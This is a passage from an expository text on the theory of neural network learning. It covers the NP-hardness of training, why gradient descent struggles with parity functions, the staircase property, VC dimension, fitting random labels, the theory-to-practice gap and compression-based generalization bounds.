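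Even when a proof gives explicit weights, training may find very different ones. Mejri (2026), in *Differentiable Horn Programs*, constructs weights for a network that draws every conclusion that follows from rules such as "if A and B, then C". With these weights, the network made no mistakes in 2,000 test cases, on rule sets with up to 504 statements. Gradient descent ended far from the constructed weights, yet the trained networks could still be quite accurate. Peri and colleagues gave a similar warning about their ladder of monomials. So training can succeed without finding the weights in a proof, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, makes the same reservation about a construction for ReLU networks.

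### Fitting a small network can be hard

In 1989 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of only three threshold units, two in the hidden layer and one at the output, has weights that reproduce all the labels in a list of examples, where each example has n inputs and a label of 0 or 1. An algorithm that solved every case of this problem in a time bounded by a power of the problem's size would make it possible to solve thousands of other problems that quickly, including many in scheduling and routing, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. The problem is easy for a single threshold unit, because linear programming can determine whether a plane separates the examples labeled 0 from those labeled 1.

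The hardness of training ReLU units does not clearly follow from this result, so *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves it separately. Even for a single ReLU unit, it is NP-hard to find weights that minimise or nearly minimise the squared error on a given set of examples.

Training a single ReLU unit is hard only when no unit fits the data exactly. If one does, we can find it by linear programming, since each example with a positive label y gives the equation w·x + b = y, and each example with label 0 gives the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0. With more units, even exact fitting becomes hard. Boob (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, proved that training a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard, and *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* notes that this holds even when some weights fit the data perfectly.

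These theorems are about finding the best weights for a network of fixed size on the worst possible data. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) calls its data sets "pathological" because they encode intractable combinatorial problems.

Larger networks can avoid this difficulty. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden unit per example can fit any finite data set exactly. For threshold units, we can write down the weights. We choose a direction w in which all the values w·x are different, and sort the examples by this value. We then place one unit's threshold just below each example's value, and set that unit's output weight to the difference between the example's label and the previous one. The network's output then equals the label at every example. Finding these weights takes almost no computation, but between the examples the output may be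 far from the target function.

### Parity functions

Gradient descent can struggle to learn monomials that another algorithm learns easily. Suppose every input is 1 or −1. Squares then equal 1, so every monomial reduces to a product of different inputs, such as x₂x₅x₇x₉. Such a product is called a parity function, and it equals 1 if an even number of its inputs are −1 and −1 if an odd number are.

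Each quadratic layer can double the degree, so two of them can compute this parity exactly. One hidden layer of ReLU units can too, because a parity can be written as a zigzag function of the sum of the relevant inputs.

Now suppose the label is the product of 4 of 30 inputs, but we do not know which 4. There are 27,405 possibilities. A wrong product agrees with a random example's label half the time, so 25 examples rule out all the wrong ones with probability above 99.9%. A computer can check every possibility in a moment.

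If any number of inputs may be relevant, there are about a billion possibilities for 30 inputs, and each further input doubles the number. But we can still find the answer with Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if input i is relevant and 0 if not. The label is −1 exactly when an odd number of relevant inputs are −1, so each example gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. Take three inputs and these examples:

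| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, −1) | 1 | s₁ + s₃ is even |
| (1, −1, −1) | −1 | s₂ + s₃ is odd |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even |

Comparing the first and last equations gives s₂ = 0. The middle one then gives s₃ = 1, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label is x₁x₃. For 30 inputs, 40 random examples are enough with probability above 99.9%.

Gaussian elimination needs exact labels. If even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like nᶜᵏ, where k is the number of relevant inputs out of n and c is a positive constant (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

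### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the target, and let the loss be half the average squared error over all inputs. Let g(x) be the rate at which p(x) changes with one particular weight. The entry of the gradient for that weight is

average of (p − h)·g = average of p·g − average of h·g

The average of p·g does not depend on the target. All the information about the target is in the average of h·g, which measures how well h and g match.

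Different parities do not match each other. For example, x₁x₂ times x₂x₃ equals x₁x₃, which is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is 0. Parities therefore behave like perpendicular arrows of length 1, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of a function g's matches with different parities add up to at most the average of g². Averaged over M candidate parities, the squared match is at most 1/M times the average of g². *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) states the result for the whole gradient. If G² is the sum, over all weights, of the average of g², then the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a mean square of at most G²/M.

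The bound holds for any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights, at any fixed setting of those weights. With 4 relevant inputs out of 30, M is 27,405, so the signal is typically at most 1/165 of G. With 100 inputs, any number of which may be relevant, M is 2¹⁰⁰ and the signal is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to resolve.

Sampling makes the problem worse, because an average over B examples has a random error of about G/√B, which hides the signal unless B is at least about as large as M. If k of the n inputs are relevant and k is fixed, M grows like nᵏ.

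The remaining signal still distinguishes the relevant inputs from the irrelevant one. For the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) and the target x₁x₂, g for the weight on xᵢ is xᵢ if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is positive for four of the eight inputs: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The average of h·g is ¼ for the weights on x₁ and x₂, and −¼ for the weight on x₃. By symmetry, the average of p·g is the same for all three weights. A gradient step therefore raises the weights on the two relevant inputs relative to the third.

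With more inputs, the gap remains but shrinks quickly. For 31 inputs, 4 of them relevant, it is about 0.003, and a batch needs about 65,000 examples before the sampling error is that small. For 101 inputs, 10 of them relevant, the gap is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a batch needs about 170 trillion examples.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that uninformative average gradients do not prove that SGD must fail. The gradient for a single example contains the factor p − h, which reveals the label, so the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients. The paper's forerunner, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectured that gradient descent could learn random parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights. The negative results apply to methods that use only average gradients, or only gradients of limited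 precision.

### What training on parities found

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10d units on random parities of d inputs, where each input was included in the parity with probability ½. The network can represent every such parity, but its accuracy fell as d grew. At around d = 30, where about 15 inputs mattered, it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

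Barak and colleagues had more success with fewer relevant inputs. They tried 10, 20 and 30 inputs (n) with 2, 3 or 4 relevant ones (k), on 15 network designs ranging from a single sine-wave unit to a layer of 1,000 ReLU units. For every combination, some learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew as a power of n, with an exponent that increased with k, and the growth became steeper on larger problems.

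In most of these runs the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give evidence that, despite the sudden drop, SGD did not find the answer by chance. A random search sometimes succeeds early, and none of a million runs did. Their analysis shows that the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights grows steadily while the error barely changes.

Scaling up does not always help. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on parities in which half the inputs were relevant. A model trained on 8,000 examples for 10,000 steps did better than one twice as wide, trained on 240,000 examples for 20,000 steps. With batches of 256, the smaller model was trained on each example about 320 times and the larger one about 21 times. With many examples, accuracy was low even on the training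 data, so the larger model had not memorised its data. Ordinary layered networks improved steadily with more data.

A larger network can learn in fewer training steps. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that identifies any parity of k relevant inputs from a single gradient. It avoids the search by containing a small subnetwork for every product of k − 1 inputs, and only the subnetworks that match the target respond. For k = 4 and 30 inputs, there are 4,060 such products and the network has 16,240 units. For general k and n inputs, its size grows like nᵏ⁻¹.

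Training on intermediate answers also helps. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of images, each showing one sloping line, to determine whether the number of lines sloping downwards was even or odd. A network trained only on the final answer learned much more slowly than one also trained on the slope of each line, and it made no progress when the sets contained enough images. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a related result for transformers that learn to write down intermediate products. The paper splits a product of eight inputs into smaller products, much as the induction on quadratic layers does.

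### Targets whose simple terms guide training

Some targets contain their own intermediate answers. Compare x₁x₂x₃ with

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where each term adds one new input to the previous one. Take a single unit ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ½) whose three input weights start at 0. For an input that the unit does not use yet, the average of p·g is 0, so only the average of h·g matters. A positive average raises the weight and a negative one lowers it.

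- At the start, the average is 1 for w₁ and 0 for the other two weights, so only w₁ moves.
- Once w₁ has reached 1, the average is ½ for w₂ and still 0 for w₃.
- If w₂ also reaches 1, the average for w₃ is −¼, so w₃ starts to move as well.

For the target x₁x₂x₃ alone, all three averages are 0 at the start, so the weights do not move. Random starting weights would break the tie, but only through the tiny gaps calculated above.

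Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues call this pattern the staircase property. Paren summarises their result as a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for SGD on a network with one hidden layer to learn a function of a few inputs. In later work they define the leap complexity as the largest number of new inputs that training has to pick up at once. It is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for x₁x₂x₃, and the number of training steps grows steeply with it.

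### Hard to learn without bad local minima

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that targets can be hard to learn even without local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, although better settings exist elsewhere. Failed training, which people often explain by local minima, can therefore have other causes.

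Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which arrange multiplications in a tree. Each node receives lists of numbers from the nodes below it and returns weighted sums of products, with one factor from each list. These networks can compute any parity. They prove that, if the network can represent the target, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its output is a global minimum. From any other setting of the weights that does not fit the target, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the theorem about local minima in Lean.

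Parities remain hard for these networks because full-batch gradient descent uses only averages, and Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no algorithm can learn parities efficiently from approximate averages alone. Furman and colleagues show as a corollary that gradient descent cannot learn ReLU networks of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps. So some functions that such networks can represent take too many steps to learn, though most may still be easy. The corollary does not cover SGD with small batches, although other work extends such results to SGD with moderate batch sizes and limited precision.

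The obstacle in the parity case is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but a way down exists. Furman and colleagues examine a setting of the weights that represents a half-learned parity of n inputs. Close to it, moving the weights a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. For 32 inputs the power is 17, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷, and gradient descent can hardly find the way down.

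Their theorem uses the squared error averaged over all inputs, requires a tree without loops, and assumes that the network can represent the target. Furman and colleagues show that bad local minima can appear when these conditions are dropped, and some ordinary neural networks do have such minima.

### Very wide networks and practical targets

Hardness results do not contradict the success of neural networks, because they concern the worst targets and the worst data. There are also positive theorems about training, mostly for very wide networks. In such a network, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output a great deal, so the rates g(x) hardly change during training. Let eⱼ be the error on example j. A gradient step of size η moves the weights by −η times the sum of eⱼg(xⱼ), where g(xⱼ) is now the list of rates for all the weights. The error on example i therefore changes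 by approximately

−η · (sum over j of Hᵢⱼeⱼ), where Hᵢⱼ = g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ)

If no nonzero combination of errors makes this sum zero for every i, then every small enough step shrinks the errors by at least a fixed factor. For two examples with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 1 and H₁₂ = H₂₁ = ½, a step with η = ½ turns the errors (1, 1) into (¼, ¼) and (1, −1) into (¾, −¾). After 25 steps, both pairs of errors are below 0.1% of their starting size.

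In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random weights can drive the squared training error of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to zero exponentially fast. The proof requires that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin and that the layer is wide enough. The required width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is 10¹⁸ units for a thousand examples, before constants. Later proofs need less width and cover deeper networks.

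These theorems are compatible with the hardness of parity because they concern only the training examples. A wide network can fit a thousand examples of a parity perfectly and still do no better than chance on new inputs. As long as its weights stay near their starting values, its features stay essentially fixed. Barak and colleagues point out that no fixed set of features can fit all sparse parities well unless it is extremely large. Their small networks succeeded because the weights moved far enough to form new features.

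The hardness of parity also depends on the inputs being independent and balanced. Suppose each input is 1 with probability ¾ and −1 otherwise, so its average is ½, and the label is x₁x₂x₃. The covariance between the label and x₁ is then ¼ − 1/16 = 3/16, while for any irrelevant input it is 0. The relevant inputs can now be detected one at a time, as in the staircase.

The order of the examples can help too. Suppose each example differs from the previous one in a single randomly chosen input. If the label changes, that input must be relevant. With 4 relevant inputs out of 30, it takes 62.5 steps on average to change all 4 at least once. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that gradient-based training with a suitable loss picks up this information by itself. But noisy gradient descent with large batches and standard losses still faces much the same barrier as with independent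 examples.

Practical targets are often learnable, as with the handwritten digits that several networks described above classify accurately. This has been observed on particular tasks and does not follow from any universal approximation theorem. Furman and colleagues argue that any explanation must rely on some property that practical targets have and worst-case targets lack, since an argument that worked for every target would also apply to parities. Staircases and unbalanced inputs are candidates for this property, but nobody has shown that they explain how networks learn to recognize photographs or predict text.

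### Networks that cannot express their target

A network may fail to learn a function it can express, but training cannot reach a function that the network can neither represent nor approximate. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, using networks whose limits they could calculate exactly.

Their tasks use arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97. For example, given whole numbers a and b from 0 to 96, the network has to find the remainder of 2a + b. The network receives them as points on the unit circle, x₁ = ωᵃ and x₂ = ωᵇ, where ω = e^(2πi/97). The correct output for ma + nb is then the monomial x₁ᵐx₂ⁿ.

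The hidden units have no bias and raise a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ to the power k, so a layer of any width can output only combinations of the k + 1 monomials of degree k. With k = 3, these are x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³, so the network can represent 2a + b but not a + b. Like parities, different monomials are uncorrelated over all pairs, so the output with the lowest average squared error for a + b is 0, and that error is 1. Kam and colleagues prove that nearly the same lower bound holds on a large random training set, whatever the width.

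They trained networks with 128 hidden units on 39 tasks for each k from 2 to 6, with three random starts each, for 585 runs in total. The algebra predicted that 510 would fail, and all 510 did, with accuracy on the training examples no better than chance. It predicted that the other 75 would succeed, and 74 did. The remaining run succeeded when trained for more steps with a limit on the size of the gradient.

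An ordinary ReLU network memorised the training examples for every task, but that network also used a different input format and loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function. A cleaner test kept the power units but allowed training to adjust the numbers that represent a and b. The network then learned 38 of the 39 tasks, all except the product ab. The correct outputs for ab form a 97 × 97 matrix of rank 97, and this network can produce only matrices of rank k + 1, which is at most 7. So whether a network can represent a task depends on the form of its inputs as well as its units.

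Kam and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, forcing its signal through only d numbers. With d = 1 or 2, it could not fit the training examples. With d = 4 or 8, it fitted them but did not learn to add new pairs within 50,000 steps. With d = 16 or more, it learned both, and the delay between the two shrank from 15,000 steps at d = 16 to about 5,000 at d = 128.

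## How much data is needed

Some of Kam and colleagues' networks fitted every training example of addition modulo 97 but could not add new pairs. Universality does not prevent this, and in one respect makes it worse, because a finite set of examples can never single out one function from a family that can fit anything.

### Fitting the examples leaves the rest open

As we saw, Hornik and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer network with n units can take any values at n different inputs. Applied to the n training inputs and one new input, their theorem implies that for every number v, some network with n + 1 units matches all the training examples and returns v at the new input. Without some further assumption, we can't infer anything from the examples about the correct output at the new input.

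*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives a ReLU version that needs only 2n + d parameters for n examples with d inputs each. It follows the construction for threshold units, placing the bend of one ReLU unit just before each example. All n units share the same d input weights, so each unit adds only its own bias and output weight. Fitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each a list of 3,072 numbers, would take 103,072 parameters.

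Polynomials behave the same way once they have more coefficients than there are examples. Each example gives one linear equation for the coefficients, so fixing D coefficients takes at least D examples. Suppose f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The polynomial x + c·x(1 − x) fits both examples for every c, and at x = ½ it equals ½ + c/4, which can be any number. A third example at x = ½ fixes c, and so determines the polynomial of degree at most 2.

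With several inputs, D examples are enough only if they are suitably placed. A polynomial of degree 2 in x and y has six coefficients, but six points on the unit circle do not determine them, because x² + y² − 1 is zero at all six. A polynomial of degree 2 in the pixels of an MNIST digit has 308,505 coefficients, and the training set has only 60,000 images. Each monomial that helps make quadratic layers universal also has a coefficient that the data must determine.

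### The no-free-lunch theorem

Switching to another learning method does not help, as a small example shows. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no features, so there are 8 possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A method is given the labels of 4 inputs and has to predict the other 4. The examples are consistent with 2⁴ = 16 targets. At each unseen input, half of these targets have the label 0 and half have the label 1, so any prediction is wrong for half of them. Averaged over the 16 targets, every method therefore gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin.

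The no-free-lunch theorem is the general version. For any learning method, any number m of examples and any set of 2m equally likely inputs, there is a labelling of the inputs for which the method has an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof uses the same count. The m examples leave at least half of the inputs unseen, so the expected error rate, averaged over all targets, is at least 1/4. Some target must therefore have an expected error rate of at least 1/4. For that target, the error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise, since an error rate is never above 1, its expected value would be below 1/7 + (6/7)·(1/8) = 1/4.

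In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) draw the usual lesson that every learning method needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others, and that any such bias suits only some problems.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out learning, because it averages over all target functions, and nearly all of those have no pattern. Writing down an arbitrary yes-or-no function of 784 black-or-white pixels takes 2⁷⁸⁴ bits, or about 10²³⁶. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* uses a similar count to argue that the functions people want to learn must have far more structure than arbitrary ones.

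### VC dimension

One way to build in a preference is to restrict the family of functions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how restricted a family of yes-or-no functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the family can label in every possible way.

A straight line in the plane can classify points by giving the label 1 to one side and 0 to the other. Such lines can label the corners of a triangle in all 8 ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all 16 ways. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3.

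In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that if a family of functions has a finite VC dimension, the error rate on a large enough random sample is a reliable estimate of the true error rate for every function in the family at once, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The sample size needed grows with the VC dimension. They also proved that if the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough to guarantee this for every distribution.

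A universal family always has infinite VC dimension. For any n distinct points, each labelled 1 or −1, some continuous function equals the label at every point. The family contains a network that stays within ½ of this function, so the network's output has the correct sign at every point. A guarantee that requires finite VC dimension therefore never covers a universal family as a whole.

A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, but it is not universal. Tang (2026), in the lecture *Machine Learning*, gives a bound of order E log E for networks with E connections, which is the standard bound for threshold units. For ReLU networks with W weights, the limit is about W², and Yarotsky's lower bound relies on this limit.

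The number of parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the functions sin(αx), which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension if the sign is the label. At the points 1 and ½, the values α = 1, 4, 7 and 10 give the signs (+, +), (−, +), (+, −) and (−, −). The same works for any finite number of the points 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For every choice of signs there is an α that produces it, because sin(α/2ᵏ) is negative exactly when the kth binary digit of the whole part of α/π is 1, counting from 0 at the right. Networks of bounded size still have finite VC dimension, even though some network can approximate each of these functions on an interval, because faster oscillation takes a larger network.

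### Networks that fit random labels

Going by VC dimension, large networks should need far more training examples than people give them. Zhang and colleagues exposed this conflict by training standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows their results without the usual regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely.

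| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy is at chance, about 10%. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million random labels.

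Each network has the same VC dimension whether it is trained on true or random labels, so VC dimension cannot explain why it predicts well only after training on true labels. Regularization does not explain the difference either, since random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%.

The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces this puzzle to earlier work by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998. The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that kernel machines, which predict from an input's similarity to the training examples, can also fit their data perfectly and still do well on new inputs.

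Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gets the same behaviour from a polynomial of degree 150. The trick is a penalty that grows with the degree, such as γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. Take γ = 10 and the two examples from before, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The first forces the constant term to be zero, and the second forces the remaining coefficients to add up to 1. The penalty is smallest when each coefficient is a tenth of the one before, which gives

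0.9x + 0.09x² + 0.009x³ + … = 9x/(10 − x)

On the unit interval, this curve stays within 0.027 of the straight line through the two points. The polynomial has up to 151 coefficients and is fitted to only two examples, but the penalty leads to a sensible fit. The same model will also fit noise if the examples contain noise.

A related finding is double descent, which Belkin and colleagues described in 2019 and which Wilson traces to work in physics from 1989. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the examples exactly, and then falls again. At that size, the model has almost no freedom in how it fits the examples, and any noise in them distorts it badly. A larger model can fit them in many ways, and training can end at a smoother one. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand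 about 95% of double descent. The lectures consider it an open question when fitting noise does harm.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Suppose we know that small networks approximate the target well. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, ask how much this helps a method that sees only the target's values at m sampled inputs. For a number α, they consider the functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that ReLU networks with n nonzero weights can approximate uniformly to within n^(−α), for every n, with limits on the networks' depth and the size of their weights. With α = 2, for example, 100 weights give an error of at most 0.0001. Since each sampled value gives one equation for the weights, we might hope to reach the same error with about 100 samples.

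A polynomial of degree n in d variables has about nᵈ coefficients. If polynomials of degree n approximate every function in a class to within n^(−α), then some method can approximate any function in the class with essentially the same accuracy from about nᵈ of its sampled values.

Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that this hope fails for networks. No method can guarantee a uniform error from m samples that shrinks faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. Guaranteeing an error of ε therefore takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, which is 10²⁰ for ten inputs and ε = 0.01. If the depth is unlimited, the guaranteed error does not shrink like any power of m.

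The reason is that small ReLU networks can produce narrow spikes. With ten inputs, consider

ReLU(T₁(x₁) + T₂(x₂) + … + T₁₀(x₁₀) − 9)

where each T is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within an interval of length 1/10. If any input is outside its interval, the tents add up to at most 9 and the output is 0. At the centre the output is 1. Each tent takes three ReLU units, so the whole network has 31 units and at most 92 nonzero weights.

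Cutting each side of the cube into ten parts gives 10¹⁰ cells, and a spike of this kind fits into any of them. A method that takes fewer than 10¹⁰ samples misses at least one cell. The spike in that cell and the zero function are both 0 at every sampled input, so the method must return the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not help, because every value so far has been 0.

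Polynomials avoid the gap because a polynomial with few coefficients cannot have a narrow spike. They are no better at learning the spike, since they would need a very high degree to approximate it. Small networks can represent more kinds of function than polynomials with equally few coefficients, which makes the networks harder to identify from samples.

### High accuracy at every input

The rates in the theory-to-practice gap hold up to unknown constants. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy is Intractable*, give an explicit bound. Suppose that all we know is that the target is a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of width up to 3d, and no weight larger than c. Any method that guarantees a uniform error of at most ε for all such targets needs at least

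m ≥ (Ω/(32dε))ᵈ samples, where Ω = cᴸ(3d)ᴸ⁻¹/48

For ε = 1/1024 this simplifies to

m ≥ (2·cᴸ·(3d)ᴸ⁻²)ᵈ

With c = 1 and L = 3, the bound is 144 samples for two inputs, 5,832 for three and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ten. The networks with ten inputs have only 1,291 weights. In Berner and colleagues' own example, with 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, the bound is about 10¹⁶⁰.

They also prove an upper bound with the same power of ε, using a lookup table that returns a nearby sampled value at each input. So no method can achieve a better power of ε if the guarantee has to cover every network in the class.

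The bound depends heavily on how large the weights may be. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 1, then Ω is 1/24. With ten inputs and ε = 1/1024, the bound is less than one sample, so it rules out nothing at that accuracy. The theorem concerns the worst target in the class, and Berner and colleagues do not settle whether typical targets are as hard.

To test ordinary training, they ran 8,640 experiments with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. In each, they trained a network to match sampled values of another network with random weights. The largest error was consistently much larger than the average error, and with one input it seemed to stop decreasing as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about eleven times the average, because the target had spikes between the samples.

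Training can leave large errors even when the samples contain enough information to avoid them. Berner and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19. The target is smooth and has more than 100 samples per oscillation, so joining neighbouring samples with straight lines would typically keep the error between them below about 0.02.

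### Why average error is easier

A narrow spike hardly changes the average error, so a method that only has to make the average error small can miss it.

A counting argument shows that far fewer samples are enough if the network may be wrong on 1% of inputs. Take the networks with ten inputs and 1,291 weights, and store each weight in 32 bits. There are 2^41,312 such networks, and we assume that the target is one of them. Call a network bad if it disagrees with the target on more than 1% of inputs. A bad network matches n random examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that any bad network matches them all is at most 2^41,312 · 0.99ⁿ. This is below 1% once n reaches about 2.9 million, compared with the roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ examples used to guarantee every input. With 2.9 million examples, the probability is at least 99% that every network in the class that fits them all is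 right on at least 99% of inputs.

The argument works because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of networks. It does not show how to find a network that fits the examples, and finding one may be computationally infeasible.

Even the average error shrinks slowly in the worst case as samples are added. For functions that small networks approximate at a high rate α, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that some method achieves a root-mean-square error of nearly m^(−1/2) from m samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, prove that no method can guarantee a rate better than about m^(−(1/2 + 1/d)), where d is the number of inputs. When d is large, guaranteeing a tenfold smaller error therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, however well small networks approximate the target.

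### What universality cannot explain

These lower bounds assume that we know nothing about the target except that a network approximates or represents it. The standard reply is that real targets have more structure, and that training favours some of the networks that fit the examples over others.

Universality does not support this reply because many methods have it, including polynomials and decision trees. Tang also lists mixtures of bell curves, and the essay on approximation adds lookup tables. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), universal approximation theorems show only that networks form a large class, and good predictions also require a suitable inductive bias.

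The random-label experiments show that universality does not guarantee accuracy on new images. The network with one hidden layer is the kind that the 1989 theorems cover. It and Inception both fitted the training images perfectly when trained on the true labels without regularization, but on new images it was right 50.51% of the time and Inception 85.75%. Inception has about a third more parameters, but its main difference is that it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. This suits photographs, where an object can appear anywhere.

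**Targets made of parts.** Deep networks may do well because many real targets consist of simple steps, each using a few earlier results. As we saw, such targets need far smaller networks, and by the counting argument smaller networks need fewer examples. The essay on approximation favours this explanation. Its evidence is mostly artificial functions that deep networks can represent at a much smaller size than shallow ones. Tang notes that some researchers consider these functions pathological. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey from a statistical viewpoint, notes that none of the results it reviews show that greater depth helps networks train or predict well.

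In many experiments, networks learn the slowly varying part of a target before the rapid variations, which helps if the rapid variations are mostly noise. But the essay on approximation cites work in which a different activation function removed this tendency and improved results on some image tasks. Shallow networks also show the tendency, so it does not explain why depth helps.

With a linear model, we can work out which fit gradient descent selects. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 2) with the value 5, so the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent that starts from zero always moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at w = (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) also fit, but they are farther from zero. In general, gradient descent from zero on a linear model finds the weights closest to zero that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues proposed this as a clue to what happens in neural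 networks.

Nobody has found an equally simple rule for deep networks, and some evidence suggests that gradient descent is not essential. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training examples. The results were competitive with ordinary training.

Choosing weights at random from the settings that fit the examples can work if most of those settings are good. Suppose a network of width w and depth D computes the target exactly, and we use a wider network of width W. We can copy the small network into w units of each layer and set the connections into them from the other units to zero. The remaining weights can take any value, so this fixes only about wW of the W² weights in each layer. If each weight has q possible values, at least a fraction q^(−wWD) of all settings compute the target. Each setting with an error rate above ε matches n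 random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once n is well above wWD·ln(q)/ε, the settings that compute the target outnumber the bad ones that still match the examples.

With w = 5, W = 100, D = 3, q = 256 and ε = 0.1, this is about 83,000 examples. If we count all 30,000 weights of the wide network instead, we get about 1.7 million.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for weights that take finitely many values. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend it to weights that can be any real number within fixed limits, though this adds a further factor that usually grows with the depth of the small network. Their theorem also allows some wrong labels. As they acknowledge, drawing weights at random until the network fits the data is generally far too slow, so the result isolates the contribution of the architecture and does not describe how people train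 networks. The theorem also assumes that a small network explains the data.

**Compression.** Wilson argues that networks favour simple functions and that a classical bound turns this into a guarantee. If we fix a file format in advance and a trained classifier fits into C bits, then with high probability its error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most about

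√(0.35·C/n)

The reason is again that there are few short files, so it is unlikely that any bad classifier with a short file fits many examples by luck. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a file of 1,000 bytes gives a gap of at most 24 percentage points. Above about 18,000 bytes, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The weights of the small Inception network take about 6.6 million bytes in single precision, so the bound is useful only if the network can be compressed by a factor of several hundred.

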